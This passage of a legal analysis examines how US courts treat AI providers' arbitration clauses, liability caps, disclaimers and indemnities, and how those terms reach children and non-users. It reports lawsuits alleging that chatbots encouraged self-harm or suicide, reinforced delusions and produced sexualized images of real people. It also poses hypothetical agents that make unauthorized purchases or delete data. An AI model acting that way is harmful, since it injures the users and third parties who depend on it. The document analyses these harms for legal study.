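| Fees paid by OpenAI | $27,650,000 | $553,000 |
| OpenAI's fees per user | $5,530 | $110.60 |

These figures are rough, since NAM has separate rules for mass filings and fifty claims would probably take longer than five hours, but they show how much batching changes OpenAI's choices. Refunding a $3,000 holiday would be cheaper than contesting the claim without batching, which lowers the cost of contesting to about $111 per user, so OpenAI can afford to fight. For a $31.43 grocery bill, a refund would still be cheaper, but only if the users found a lawyer.

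Lawyers probably wouldn't bring these claims in batches. Batching lowers the filing fee enough to make a claim for eggs sensible, but the 5,000 users together lost only $157,150. A one-third fee would be about $52,000, or roughly $520 for each of the 100 hearings. A class action could spread the cost of proving fault over everyone affected, but with batches of 50 the lawyers would have to present much the same evidence again and again. Batching therefore removes most of the pressure of mass arbitration without restoring the savings of a class action.

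OpenAI's terms ban class actions but do not prevent either side "from participating in a class-wide settlement". OpenAI could therefore use a class settlement to end many claims at once, as DoorDash wanted to do, though a judge would have to approve it and users could opt out.

### *Heckman* and later rulings

Courts have struck down some of these procedures. In July 2021, the concert promoter Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster were waiting for a court to send an earlier case brought by ticket buyers to individual arbitration, and they expected a large number of claims if they won. They changed Ticketmaster's terms to require arbitration at a new company, New Era, which had published its mass arbitration rules on the day Live Nation became its first subscriber. The new terms covered past purchases, and anyone who opened the website accepted them.

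Under New Era's rules, one arbitrator decided three bellwether (test) cases, and the rulings became precedent for every similar claim. The hearings were confidential, so other ticket buyers might learn of a ruling only when Ticketmaster used it against them. Complaints could not exceed ten pages, and claimants had no right to obtain documents from the company. The rules allowed appeals of orders requiring a party to change its conduct, but not of refusals to issue them. In practice this would benefit only the company, because customers are the ones who request such orders.

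In October 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Live Nation's arbitration agreement, finding it unconscionable under California law. Judge William Fletcher called New Era's rules "borderline unintelligible" and noted that the company's own lawyer had struggled to explain them.

The court gave a second reason that could apply more broadly. *Concepcion* protects traditional arbitration between two parties, and all three judges agreed that the FAA does not protect New Era's kind of mass proceeding. Judge Lawrence VanDyke, who would have relied on this reason alone, questioned whether a contract can turn a process into arbitration just by calling it that. Without the Act's protection, the old *Discover Bank* rule applied, and the class waiver failed too. A company that groups claims together to save fees may therefore lose the protection *Concepcion* gives its class waiver.

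The Supreme Court declined Live Nation's request to hear the case in October 2025, as Bleemer (2025) reported in *Scotus's New Term Won't Include New Arbitration Cases. But Wait*. Defence lawyers say the Ninth Circuit's decision is narrow. The Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024) argues that it depended on unusual features of New Era's rules.

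Later rulings have gone both ways. In *Pandolfi v. Aviagames, Inc* (2025), an unpublished decision about a mobile games company, the Ninth Circuit held a batching provision unconscionable without relying on any test cases. Players could face long delays before an arbitrator decided whether the agreement was valid, which could discourage them from filing. The delays were also likely to affect only players' claims.

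Other companies have won. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge by a customer of the streaming service Starz to JAMS's decision to combine many identical filings under its own rules. The customer wanted a separate arbitration, but Starz had never refused to arbitrate, so the court had no grounds to compel it, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Plaintiff's Attempt to Contest Consolidation of Arbitration Claims* (2025). Troutman's *Managing Mass Arbitration Risk* (2026) also reports an October 2025 ruling in favour of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

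The best guide to how courts may treat OpenAI's clause is a case against the shopping app Temu, whose terms send claims to arbitration in batches of 100. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Update on Heckman v. Live Nation* explains that a district judge enforced Temu's terms, reading *Heckman* as applying only to test cases that bind other people. Like Temu's terms, OpenAI's clause has no test cases, and each batch has its own hearing. OpenAI's clause also leaves disputes over enforceability to the courts, which avoids one of the problems in *Pandolfi*.

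Under Temu's terms, batches of claims run at the same time, but OpenAI's terms don't specify an order. If each batch took five months, 100 batches would take five months if run together, or nearly 42 years one after another. NAM would probably not allow such a long delay, but the clause doesn't rule it out, and delay was central to *Pandolfi*. If the batching rule failed, OpenAI's terms would send the affected claims to individual arbitration, with a separate set of fees for each.

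A pending appeal may decide how much OpenAI's 30-day opt-out from arbitration helps. H&R Block, the tax preparation company, gave customers the same period to reject arbitration, but a California federal judge still held its staged test-case process unconscionable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief, Rios v. HRB Digital LLC* (2026) urges the Ninth Circuit to reverse, noting that customers choose half of the test cases, legal deadlines pause while they wait, and no result binds anyone else. These are improvements on New Era's rules. The effect of the opt-out is less clear, because the Ninth Circuit treated a similar right as decisive in a 2016 case against Uber, but several California courts have since disagreed.

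### What survives a waiver

Class waivers don't stop users from asking for a *public injunction*, a court order that protects the general public from unlawful conduct. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a contract must leave people some forum in which to seek one, and the Ninth Circuit later held that the FAA does not override that rule. OpenAI's and Amazon's terms both send such requests to court, but OpenAI's require the user to finish arbitrating everything else first.

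This right is narrower than it sounds, and a public injunction does not refund anyone's money. An order barring a company from advertising that its agent always asks before buying would qualify as a public injunction, since it would protect anyone who might see the advertisement. An order to repair the confirmation step might not, because it would mainly help existing users. The Ninth Circuit rejected a comparable request in 2021, holding that changes to Comcast's handling of its subscribers' data would not benefit the public as a whole.

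A waiver may also fail if a company introduces it too late. Fenwick's *How To Avoid Arbitration Pitfalls During Class Actions* reports that in January 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration agreement that an employer had imposed on members of a proposed class while their lawsuit was pending. Amazon excluded pending lawsuits from its new terms, but SpaceXSI's terms for Grok cover them.

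SpaceXSI's waiver is also vulnerable because it mainly covers lawsuits in court, where *Concepcion* does not directly protect it. A judge who applied California law could still use the *Discover Bank* rule against it. If a judge rejected the company's choice of Texas courts, however, the dispute would fall back to arbitration, and the Federal Arbitration Act would protect the waiver.

Under OpenAI's terms, if a ruling against the class-action waiver would allow a class proceeding, the whole dispute resolution section becomes unenforceable. *Split 9th Circuit Affirms Use Of Effective Vindication Rule In ERISA Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a pension case in which a similar provision was decisive. On 30 July 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the plan's class waiver prevented members from using their rights under a federal pension statute, and the arbitration clause became unenforceable as well.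 Most losses caused by agents involve ordinary contract or negligence claims, which are not based on such a statute.

Giving up the whole section follows from Scalia's worry in *Concepcion*. A company that must face a class would rather do so before a judge, whose mistakes it can appeal, than before an arbitrator whose award is almost final. OpenAI would also lose the 60-day talks, the batching rule and the jury waiver, so the class could ask for a jury.

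## Liability caps, disclaimers and indemnities in US law

Providers use liability caps, indemnities and disclaimers to try to settle in advance how much they will owe, whether an arbitrator, a small claims judge or a jury decides the claim. Disclaimers withdraw promises about quality or exclude whole kinds of damages. US courts often refuse to enforce such terms after a physical injury, but they usually enforce them when the only loss is money, which is the most common kind of loss that agents cause.

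### What is left of a $3,000 loss

For the ChatGPT user whose agent bought the wrong $3,000 holiday, OpenAI's cap of $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, works out like this:

| Subscription | Cap | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | 3% |
| $20 a month for a year | $240 | 8% |
| $200 a month, started two months ago | $400 | 13% |
| $200 a month for a year | $2,400 | 80% |

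Only someone who had paid $250 a month for a full year could recover the full loss. The subscription price has little to do with how much damage an agent can do, since a free agent with access to a saved credit card can spend as much as an expensive one. The cap is also an "aggregate" limit, so a second bad purchase probably wouldn't raise it.

The $100 minimum may be meant to protect the provider. Without it, a cap based on fees would be zero for a free product. Newman and Sawicki suspect that drafters avoid a zero cap because US courts expect damages fixed in advance to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. In 2025, a mother told US senators that Character.AI had argued it owed her family no more than $100.

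The exclusion of consequential, or knock-on, damages may remove even that, leaving only direct damages, which compensate for the value of what the company failed to deliver. OpenAI could argue that it sold access to software, so the direct loss is at most the $20 fee for a month in which the software worked badly, and the cost of the holiday is a consequence of using it. The user would answer that a shopping agent is meant to buy things. If a human travel agent booked the wrong hotel, the cost of the booking would be the obvious measure of the loss.

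The user seems to have the better argument over a mistaken purchase, though OpenAI's clause also excludes "other losses", which could mean almost anything. Someone whose agent deleted their files has a much weaker argument, because the clause lists loss of data.

A contract clause that excludes one type of damages can defeat an entire claim, as a dispute over barbecue sauce shows. New England Country Foods, a Vermont company, paid VanLaw to make the sauce it sold through the grocery chain Trader Joe's. It sued VanLaw for $6 million, accusing it of secretly promising the chain a copy of the sauce and so ending a relationship of more than 15 years. The contract set a generous cap on damages, two years' revenue from the product, but it also excluded lost profits. The company had no other losses, so the trial judge dismissed the case without reaching the cap. The California Supreme Court later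 considered the same clauses in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025).

### "As is"

Sales law in nearly every US state adds an unwritten promise that goods will be fit for their ordinary purpose. Sellers can remove that promise with conspicuous wording, and "as is" is usually enough. OpenAI's terms contain this wording in capital letters, and also disclaim any promise that the service will be accurate or that users' content will not be lost. This makes it hard for a user suing for breach of contract to identify a promise that OpenAI broke.

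The provider's advertising may not supply one either. A company's website might state that its agent always asks before buying, but the terms of 58 of the 86 products that Newman and Sawicki studied, and OpenAI's current terms, say that the written agreement is the whole agreement. Courts generally enforce such clauses against claims based on earlier promises. According to Newman and Sawicki, courts increasingly let companies use warranty exclusions to escape even claims of deliberate misrepresentation. In California, though, the Civil Code does not let anyone contract out of liability for their own fraud. Users also can't waive their rights under the state's main consumer protection statute, although courts have disagreed over whether it covers software.

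A disclaimer can also help a provider as evidence, even against someone who never accepted it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT, summarizing a lawsuit for a journalist, falsely described him as an accused embezzler. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. One was that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT warned that it could be inaccurate and the journalist had checked the output and found it false. The case did not test the liability cap, since Walters was not claiming under the contract.

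That reasoning works much less well for agents, because a warning that leads a reader to doubt a statement can't help a user stop a purchase the agent has already made.

### Terms that courts refuse to enforce

Users can challenge a cap as unconscionable. Standard terms that they can't negotiate are some evidence that the company imposed the cap unfairly, so most arguments are about whether it is harsh. In *Lhotka v. Geographic Expeditions* (2010), a customer had died on a climbing trip on Kilimanjaro, and the contract limited the family's recovery to the price of the trip, much as AI providers limit recovery to the subscription fee. A California appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration clause that contained the limit. Two years later, another California appeals court upheld an exclusion of consequential damages and lost profits in a contract between two companies for a study of food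 disinfection equipment. A consumer who lost $3,000 falls somewhere between these cases, because a 92% reduction in damages is harsh but courts are more forgiving of caps when nobody was hurt.

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code, which dates from the nineteenth century, voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to a person or property, or breaking the law. In April 2025 the California Supreme Court unanimously held that the section also applies to clauses that limit damages for wilful injury, rejecting VanLaw's argument that it covered only clauses removing all liability. Justice Goodwin Liu wrote that lawmakers had not meant to let parties negotiate "how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". The section applied even though both sides were businesses that had bargained over the clauses.

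The opinion also set out how California treats less serious conduct:

| What the provider did | Can its terms limit liability in California? |
|---|---|
| Broke a contractual promise, even deliberately | Yes, unless the limit is unconscionable |
| Was ordinarily careless | Often, but not if the service affects the public interest |
| Was grossly negligent | Generally not |
| Committed fraud or wilfully injured someone | No |

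The public interest test for ordinary carelessness comes from *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), in which a hospital made a patient waive any negligence claim before admission. The court listed six factors, including whether the service is a practical necessity, whether customers have any bargaining power, whether they can pay more for protection, and whether their person or property is under the company's control. Courts later applied the test to a residential lease. AI agents meet several of these conditions. Users accept standard terms and give the agent control of their accounts, and ChatGPT users can raise the cap only by buying a more expensive plan. An agent that books holidays is hardly a necessity, but one that pays someone's rent and renews their health insurance is closer to being one. Courts might see agents differently if people came to depend on them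 for such things.

Gross negligence is a more promising argument when a provider knew about a fault. If hundreds of users had complained that an agent was buying things without confirmation and the company left the feature running, that could be an extreme departure from ordinary care, which no contract can excuse in California. It would probably not count as wilful injury, since the company would not have meant to harm anyone. Courts in New York, Colorado, Nebraska and elsewhere also refuse to let caps protect gross or wilful misconduct, according to the cases Liu collected.

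States differ more over ordinary carelessness. Newman and Sawicki find that US courts generally enforce negligence waivers, and are doing so more often. Courts used to ask whether a waiver offended public policy, but many now ask only whether it is unconscionable, which is harder for the injured person to show. Florida is among the more permissive states. In 2015 its Supreme Court held that a charity could rely on a waiver that never used the word "negligence" after a wheelchair lift collapsed and hurt a mother at its resort for seriously ill children. Texas enforces such waivers only if the wording is explicit and conspicuous. Virginia refuses to enforce them for personal injury, and Louisiana's civil code voids clauses that limit liability in advance for physical injury or gross fault. The Virginia and Louisiana rules don't help someone who loses only money through someone else's ordinary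 carelessness.

The provider's choice of law therefore matters. OpenAI chooses California law for its US users, so a ChatGPT user in Florida has a good argument for relying on section 1668. SpaceXSI sends its users' disputes to Texas courts, where the section is unlikely to help them. Even an invalid clause can deter users from suing, since people who read that they have no claim may never ask a lawyer. OpenAI's terms state that some of the limits may not apply everywhere, but don't specify which ones.

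### Physical injury

The law is much more protective when an agent injures someone. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, allows sellers to exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Under section 2-719(3), an exclusion is presumed unconscionable when it covers personal injury caused by consumer goods, but not when the loss is commercial. The section applies only to goods, however, and courts disagree on whether software is a good, particularly when the buyer subscribes to it online and never receives a copy.

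Product liability law restricts disclaimers further. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law US judges often follow, states that disclaimers and waivers do not defeat claims for injuries caused by a defective new product. The best-known precedent is *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen bought a car whose printed warranty limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed and his wife Helen was injured. New Jersey's highest court held that the fine print did not protect the manufacturer or the dealer, even though Helen had no contract with either.

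If an agent reordered a prescription at the wrong dose and the patient became ill, these rules could remove the $100 cap. Much would depend on whether the agent counted as a product. If it was a service, the patient would normally have to prove negligence, and a negligence waiver might defeat the claim in a state like Florida. OpenAI could also point out that its service terms describe its services as not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

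### Why lost money gets the least protection

A user who has lost $3,000 but suffered no injury can use almost none of these rules. The UCC presumption and the rule against disclaimers in product cases both concern injury. Section 1668 does not apply to a simple breach of contract, however deliberate, so the user would need to show that OpenAI had broken a duty that exists apart from the contract. The rule on pure economic loss usually prevents this, and a finding of gross negligence would not necessarily solve the problem. Liu's opinion cites a case in which the limit on damages would not have protected the defendant against a fraud claim, but the claim failed because the alleged wrong was really a breach of contract.

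The reasoning behind the rule goes back to cases like *Seely v. White Motor* (1965). Seely bought a truck that bounced violently and was useless for his haulage business. The California Supreme Court held that manufacturers are liable for physical injuries regardless of their contracts, but that buyers can fairly bear the risk that a product won't meet their business needs unless the manufacturer promises it will. Seely still won because White Motor had given a written warranty, but AI providers give no such warranty for their agents.

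Providers have a reasonable case for liability caps. A company that charges $20 a month can't insure every purchase its customers' agents make, and if it had to, it might charge more or build agents that do less. Users can also protect themselves by setting a spending limit. These arguments are persuasive when the customer is a company that negotiated its contract and could have bought better protection. They are less persuasive for consumers, who can't bargain over the terms and often can't tell how reliable the agent is. They also don't justify capping the provider's liability when the user set a spending limit and the agent ignored it.

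Deleted data is the main borderline case between property damage and purely financial loss. If a court treats a wiped database as damaged property, a company such as PocketOS can bring a negligence claim, and in California the provider could not limit its liability for gross negligence. If the court treats the deletion as a purely financial loss, the contract governs, and its terms usually exclude liability for lost data.

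### Whether AI software is a product

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, decided by a federal trial court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the Character.AI app. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the product liability claims, arguing that the app was a service. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

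Florida law does not define "product", and the standard examples are physical things such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in cases over violent video games and the Dungeons & Dragons books. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems or block indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects like these rather than from ideas expressed in the conversations. She relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of the Lyft app for distracting the driver.

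This distinction should be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. A purchase or a deletion does not express an idea, and a missing confirmation step is plainly a design choice. Separating the design from the words is the hardest part of a chatbot case, and an injured person suing over an agent's action would not have to do it.

Conway also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI had been built at Google and that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. Conway noted that the claim would have failed if the app had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. By the same reasoning, a developer like Anthropic might be liable for a defective model inside another company's coding agent if it had helped build the model into that agent.

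*Garcia* is only one trial judge's ruling at an early stage. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes, and the parties then settled before any court ruled on the merits. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), by Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises companies, treats the product question as open. The law professor Eric Goldman, sceptical from the start, suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also saw a chance that such lawsuits would overwhelm the AI industry.

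Rulings since then have not settled the question:

- In November 2025 a federal judge in Illinois wrote in *Beyer v. DraftKings*, a case against a betting company, that whether software and AI are products "must be treated thoughtfully". The lawyers Berbari and Laws cite the case as a sign that courts are moving away from treating all software as a service.
- In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court had not been willing to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California should do so.
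- In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought a group of lawsuits against OpenAI together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve of them, most alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts. The order decided only that one judge should handle them, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service".

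Google took a similar position in May 2026, when it asked a California federal court to dismiss a father's claim over his son's suicide. According to Mealey's, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. The Minnesota article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) also considers it unclear whether strict liability covers language models.

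The verdict against Meta and YouTube shows that plaintiffs can win without a ruling that software is a product. In that case they have to prove negligence, and the defendant may be able to rely on a negligence waiver. Even so, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers, warns companies that disclaimers and licence terms "lose practical force long before verdict" once a case looks like a familiar story about missing safeguards. That warning concerns pressure to settle cases of death and serious injury, which companies are unlikely to feel over smaller losses such as a wrongly booked hotel.

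### When the user has to pay

An indemnity can require the customer to cover the provider's losses. Suppose a small gym asks an AI agent to phone 200 former members about an offer, and the agent calls them with an artificial voice without their consent. A federal statute on unwanted calls allows each person to claim $500, or $100,000 in total. They might sue the agent's provider, which has more money than the gym. Under terms like those of Cursor's Grok Bot, the gym counts as the caller and would have to reimburse the provider for its losses, which could include legal fees.

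The people who received the calls never accepted the terms, so they can still choose whom to sue. The indemnity only determines who ultimately bears the cost. A clause making the user responsible for the agent's actions reinforces the indemnity by making it harder for the user to argue that a third party's claim was really about the provider's software. It also gives the provider a defence when the user complains about a loss.

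The provider's liability to a user may be capped at $100, while the user's liability to the provider usually has no limit. Writing about copyright claims, Newman and Sawicki borrow an image from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish and compare users to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. The comparison fits users of AI agents at least as well.

Individuals who use Claude or Grok have agreed to indemnify the provider. Individuals who use ChatGPT have not, but if OpenAI had to pay a third party, it could still sue the user for the loss, arguing that the user had broken the duty to supervise the agent.

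Courts limit how far an indemnity can go. In California, a general promise to cover another company's losses normally doesn't extend to losses caused by that company's own active negligence, and Texas requires explicit wording for this. A user whose agent caused harm because of a design fault would therefore have a good defence against an indemnity claim if they could prove the fault. Individuals also rarely have enough money to make a claim worthwhile, and suing a customer brings bad publicity. Small businesses are more likely to face a claim because they have some assets and often less protection from consumer law.

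Merchants that supply product listings to OpenAI face similar terms. The *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* require them to indemnify OpenAI and limit OpenAI's own liability to $1,000. If an agent bought the wrong item because of a misleading listing, the merchant could have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as the refund.

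## Children, families and outsiders who never agreed to the terms

The clauses described so far limit the rights of people who accepted them. Agents can also harm people who did not, such as a child using a parent's account or a stranger whose photograph someone gave to a chatbot. A contract normally has no effect on people or companies that did not agree to it, whom lawyers call *non-signatories*, but courts make exceptions. In *Arthur Andersen v. Carlisle* (2009), the Supreme Court held that state contract law determines how far those exceptions go for arbitration clauses.

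### When a contract reaches someone who did not accept it

| Ground | When the contract binds a non-signatory | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Someone with authority accepted the terms for them | An office manager opens an account for a dentist |
| Third-party benefit | The contract was meant to give them rights, and they claim those rights | A family plan promises refunds to everyone in the household |
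| Estoppel | They rely on the contract, or knowingly enjoy its benefits, while rejecting its burdens | A neighbour borrows the agent and sues over a promise in the provider's terms |
| Derived claim | Their claim exists only because the user had one | An estate sues over an injury the user suffered before dying |

Suppose a woman's AI agent reorders her mother's heart medicine at the wrong dose, and the mother, who never opened an account, falls ill. If the mother had asked her daughter to manage her prescriptions, the provider could argue that the daughter accepted the terms on her behalf, although being asked to order pills may not authorize the daughter to waive her mother's right to a jury trial. Otherwise, the mother can sue for negligence in court, with no liability cap, because her claim doesn't rely on the terms.

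The law is less settled when the user dies. A *survival claim* is the claim the user could have brought, and it passes to the estate subject to any arbitration clause and liability cap. A *wrongful death claim* compensates relatives for their own loss, and states disagree about whether it derives from the user's rights. The Texas Supreme Court held that it does in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009), and sent a dead worker's parents and children to arbitration under an agreement that only he had signed. California courts usually treat the claim as the relatives' own. In *Daniels v. Sunrise Senior Living* (2013), a daughter who had signed a care home's arbitration agreement on her mother's behalf could still sue in court over her mother's death.

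Public opinion can stop a company from using its terms of service to push a case into arbitration. When a widower sued Disney over his wife's fatal allergic reaction, the company argued in 2024 that the case belonged in arbitration, partly because he had once accepted the terms of a streaming trial. It dropped the argument after an outcry.

### A child's power to cancel

US states generally let people under 18 make contracts and then cancel them, which lawyers call *disaffirming*. In California a minor can do this before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if the child dies, the heirs can do it instead. No special wording is necessary.

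A delegation clause can let an arbitrator, rather than a judge, decide whether a child is bound by a contract. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11 sued the company. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that an arbitrator should decide whether her age let her escape the contract, because a minor's contract is valid until the minor cancels it.

The power to cancel did not help a girl known as R.G. in *Garcia v. Roblox*, which is unrelated to the Florida lawsuit against Character.AI. Her family accused the game platform of secretly recording children's online interactions and device details, according to The National Law Review's *ARBITRATION UNLOCKED* (2026). R.G. had played since she was about nine or ten, and her parents had downloaded the app, opened accounts and supervised her. Text just below the sign-up button told users that clicking it meant accepting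 the terms, "including the arbitration clause".

On 11 February, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) sent the family's claims to arbitration. The judge agreed that R.G. could cancel the contract and that filing the lawsuit in April 2025 was enough to show she wanted to. But she had kept playing until 8 September, and the judge held that a minor can't keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations.

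The judge also held that R.G. would have had to arbitrate even if her cancellation had worked. Her parents had accepted the terms and acted for her benefit, so it was fair to hold her to their agreement. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, people could avoid arbitration by having someone else open their accounts. The judge considered the family's complaint that the terms presented a child with dense legal links irrelevant, because R.G. was bound through her parents and not through anything she had clicked herself. R.G. may still ask to add claims about her use of Roblox after 8 September.

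Under the ruling on continued use, a child has to stop using the product before relying on the power to cancel. This rule is workable for families but little known. AI agents could make it harder to follow, since an agent may keep running scheduled tasks after the child has put the phone away, and a company might call that continued use.

The ruling on parents is harder to defend because it gives a company a stronger argument against families who set up and supervise a child's account than against families who ignore it. It is one trial judge's decision, although the order cites similar rulings in cases against Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, and the carmaker Tesla.

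### The Character.AI arbitration fight

The parents in the main Texas case against Character.AI had not opened accounts for their children. On 9 December 2024 a mother identified as A.F. and another parent sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed its technology. A.F. alleges that the company's chatbots exposed her son, then 17, to sexual content, encouraged him to cut himself, and suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. The other child was 11. The parents asked the court to take the app offline until the company fixed the app's defects. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

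On 10 March 2025 Google and the two founders asked the court to order individual arbitration. They argued that Character.AI's terms covered the parents' claims even though the parents had never signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). The clause they quoted applies to disputes "between you and Character.AI", which, read literally, includes neither the parents nor Google.

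The founders had a better argument for arbitration under Texas law than Google did. In a 2007 case involving Merrill Lynch, the Texas Supreme Court let an employee rely on the firm's arbitration clause but refused to extend it to two affiliated companies. It also declined to hold that accusing several companies of acting together is enough to let all of them use one company's clause.

The parents replied on 25 March that the clause was "buried" in the app's terms and not enforceable against children. But they had agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether it was enforceable. MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) quotes them as saying that the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy had left them "no practical choice".

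A.F. (2025) explained that choice to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September in *Testimony of A.F*. She testified that Character.AI had made it clear that the family "would be stuck in appeals for years" unless they agreed to arbitrate. That threat was realistic because under *Coinbase v. Bielski* the lawsuit would have stopped during any appeal over arbitration.

According to A.F., the company relied on a contract that her son had "supposedly signed" at 15, which capped its liability at $100. By then he had needed psychiatric hospital stays and was living in a residential treatment centre. She testified that once the family began an arbitration to have the contract declared void, the company "refused to participate", and that it compelled her son to give a deposition (formal questioning by lawyers) against the advice of his mental health team. This is one side's account, and it is hard to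 check because arbitration is private.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the cases came from states including Colorado, Texas and New York, and that the filings contained no details or admission of liability. One of the cases Nolan described matches A.F.'s. The settlement came 13 months after she sued, without a public ruling on whether a 15-year-old's click could bind him or his parents. The Florida lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death settled at the same time, but by then a court had publicly ruled on whether the app was a product.

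### The ChatGPT death cases

OpenAI doesn't appear to have asked a court to send any lawsuit over a suicide to arbitration, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge was still gathering a dozen product liability cases into one court proceeding. OpenAI has instead used other parts of its terms to argue that users misused ChatGPT.

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", and OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. In its November 2025 answer to their complaint, OpenAI cited terms that require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also cited a clause under which users rely on its output at their own risk. No court appears to have ruled on these defences.

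OpenAI's rules are weak as contract arguments because Raine could have cancelled the terms while he was alive, and California law lets his heirs cancel them now. California law also treats his parents' wrongful death claim as their own. OpenAI can still use the rules as evidence that Raine used ChatGPT in ways it had forbidden, and a jury might partly blame him as a result. The parents would answer that a company can't expect a teenager in crisis to follow a document he probably never opened.

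An adult's family has fewer arguments against arbitration. One lawsuit concerns a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas, whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to ignore his family before he died by suicide. He was an adult, so nobody can cancel his contract on the ground that he was too young to agree to it. If OpenAI asked for arbitration, his estate's survival claim would be the easiest to move out of court. His relatives' own claim would probably go to arbitration too under Texas law, but not under California law, which OpenAI's terms choose.

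### People in Grok's images

For several weeks in the winter of 2025–26, X users could tell Grok to edit other people's pictures and post the results. The people whose photographs it altered had not asked it to do anything. Fortune (2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December. Whether the terms could affect the people in those images depended largely on whether they had X accounts.

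Three of the four plaintiffs in a proposed class action in San José use X. The company that makes Grok argued that those three had to sue in Texas because they had each clicked "Got it" on two notices about new terms and kept using their accounts. The fourth plaintiff, South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to use X, so that argument doesn't apply to her. She says that her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), and the images were not shared on X. In September the company failed to have the case paused or transferred, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

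Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, had an X account. She sued in New York on 15 January 2026, alleging that Grok had generated explicit images of her and that people targeted her with more as she continued to speak out. Grok's maker, then called xAI, almost immediately sued her in Texas, claiming that she had broken the terms of service by suing in New York.

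Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports that the company was relying on terms it had updated the day after St. Clair notified it of the dispute. As the headline suggests, a victim who asks Grok to remove an image is using Grok, which the company can try to treat as acceptance of its terms. Victims could therefore lose their choice of court by taking the quickest step to limit the harm.

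A New York judge ordered St. Clair's lawsuit moved to Texas. In July the judge refused to delay the move while St. Clair asked an appeals court to block it, finding that she had not shown she was likely to succeed, according to *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). Her admission that she had seen the terms had hurt her case.

In the company's own lawsuit, St. Clair asked the Texas court to dismiss the case as "jurisdictional bullying", a phrase quoted in Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). The company replied in August that she had breached terms she had signed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Judge Reed O'Connor issued a ruling on 20 October. Goldman describes the company's case as resting on St. Clair's X account, so the same argument would be of little help to the company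 against a victim who has never opened one.

### The 2022 law on sexual harassment claims

A federal law passed in 2022 lets people who allege sexual harassment or sexual assault reject an arbitration clause they accepted before the dispute arose. It doesn't affect clauses that specify which court hears a dispute, so it could not have kept St. Clair's case in New York.

The 2022 law could still matter to other people in Grok's images. If a judge rejects the company's choice of Texas courts, Grok's terms send the dispute to arbitration, which the law would let a victim refuse. The law also covers waivers of joint and class claims, including those outside an arbitration agreement, like the one in Grok's terms.

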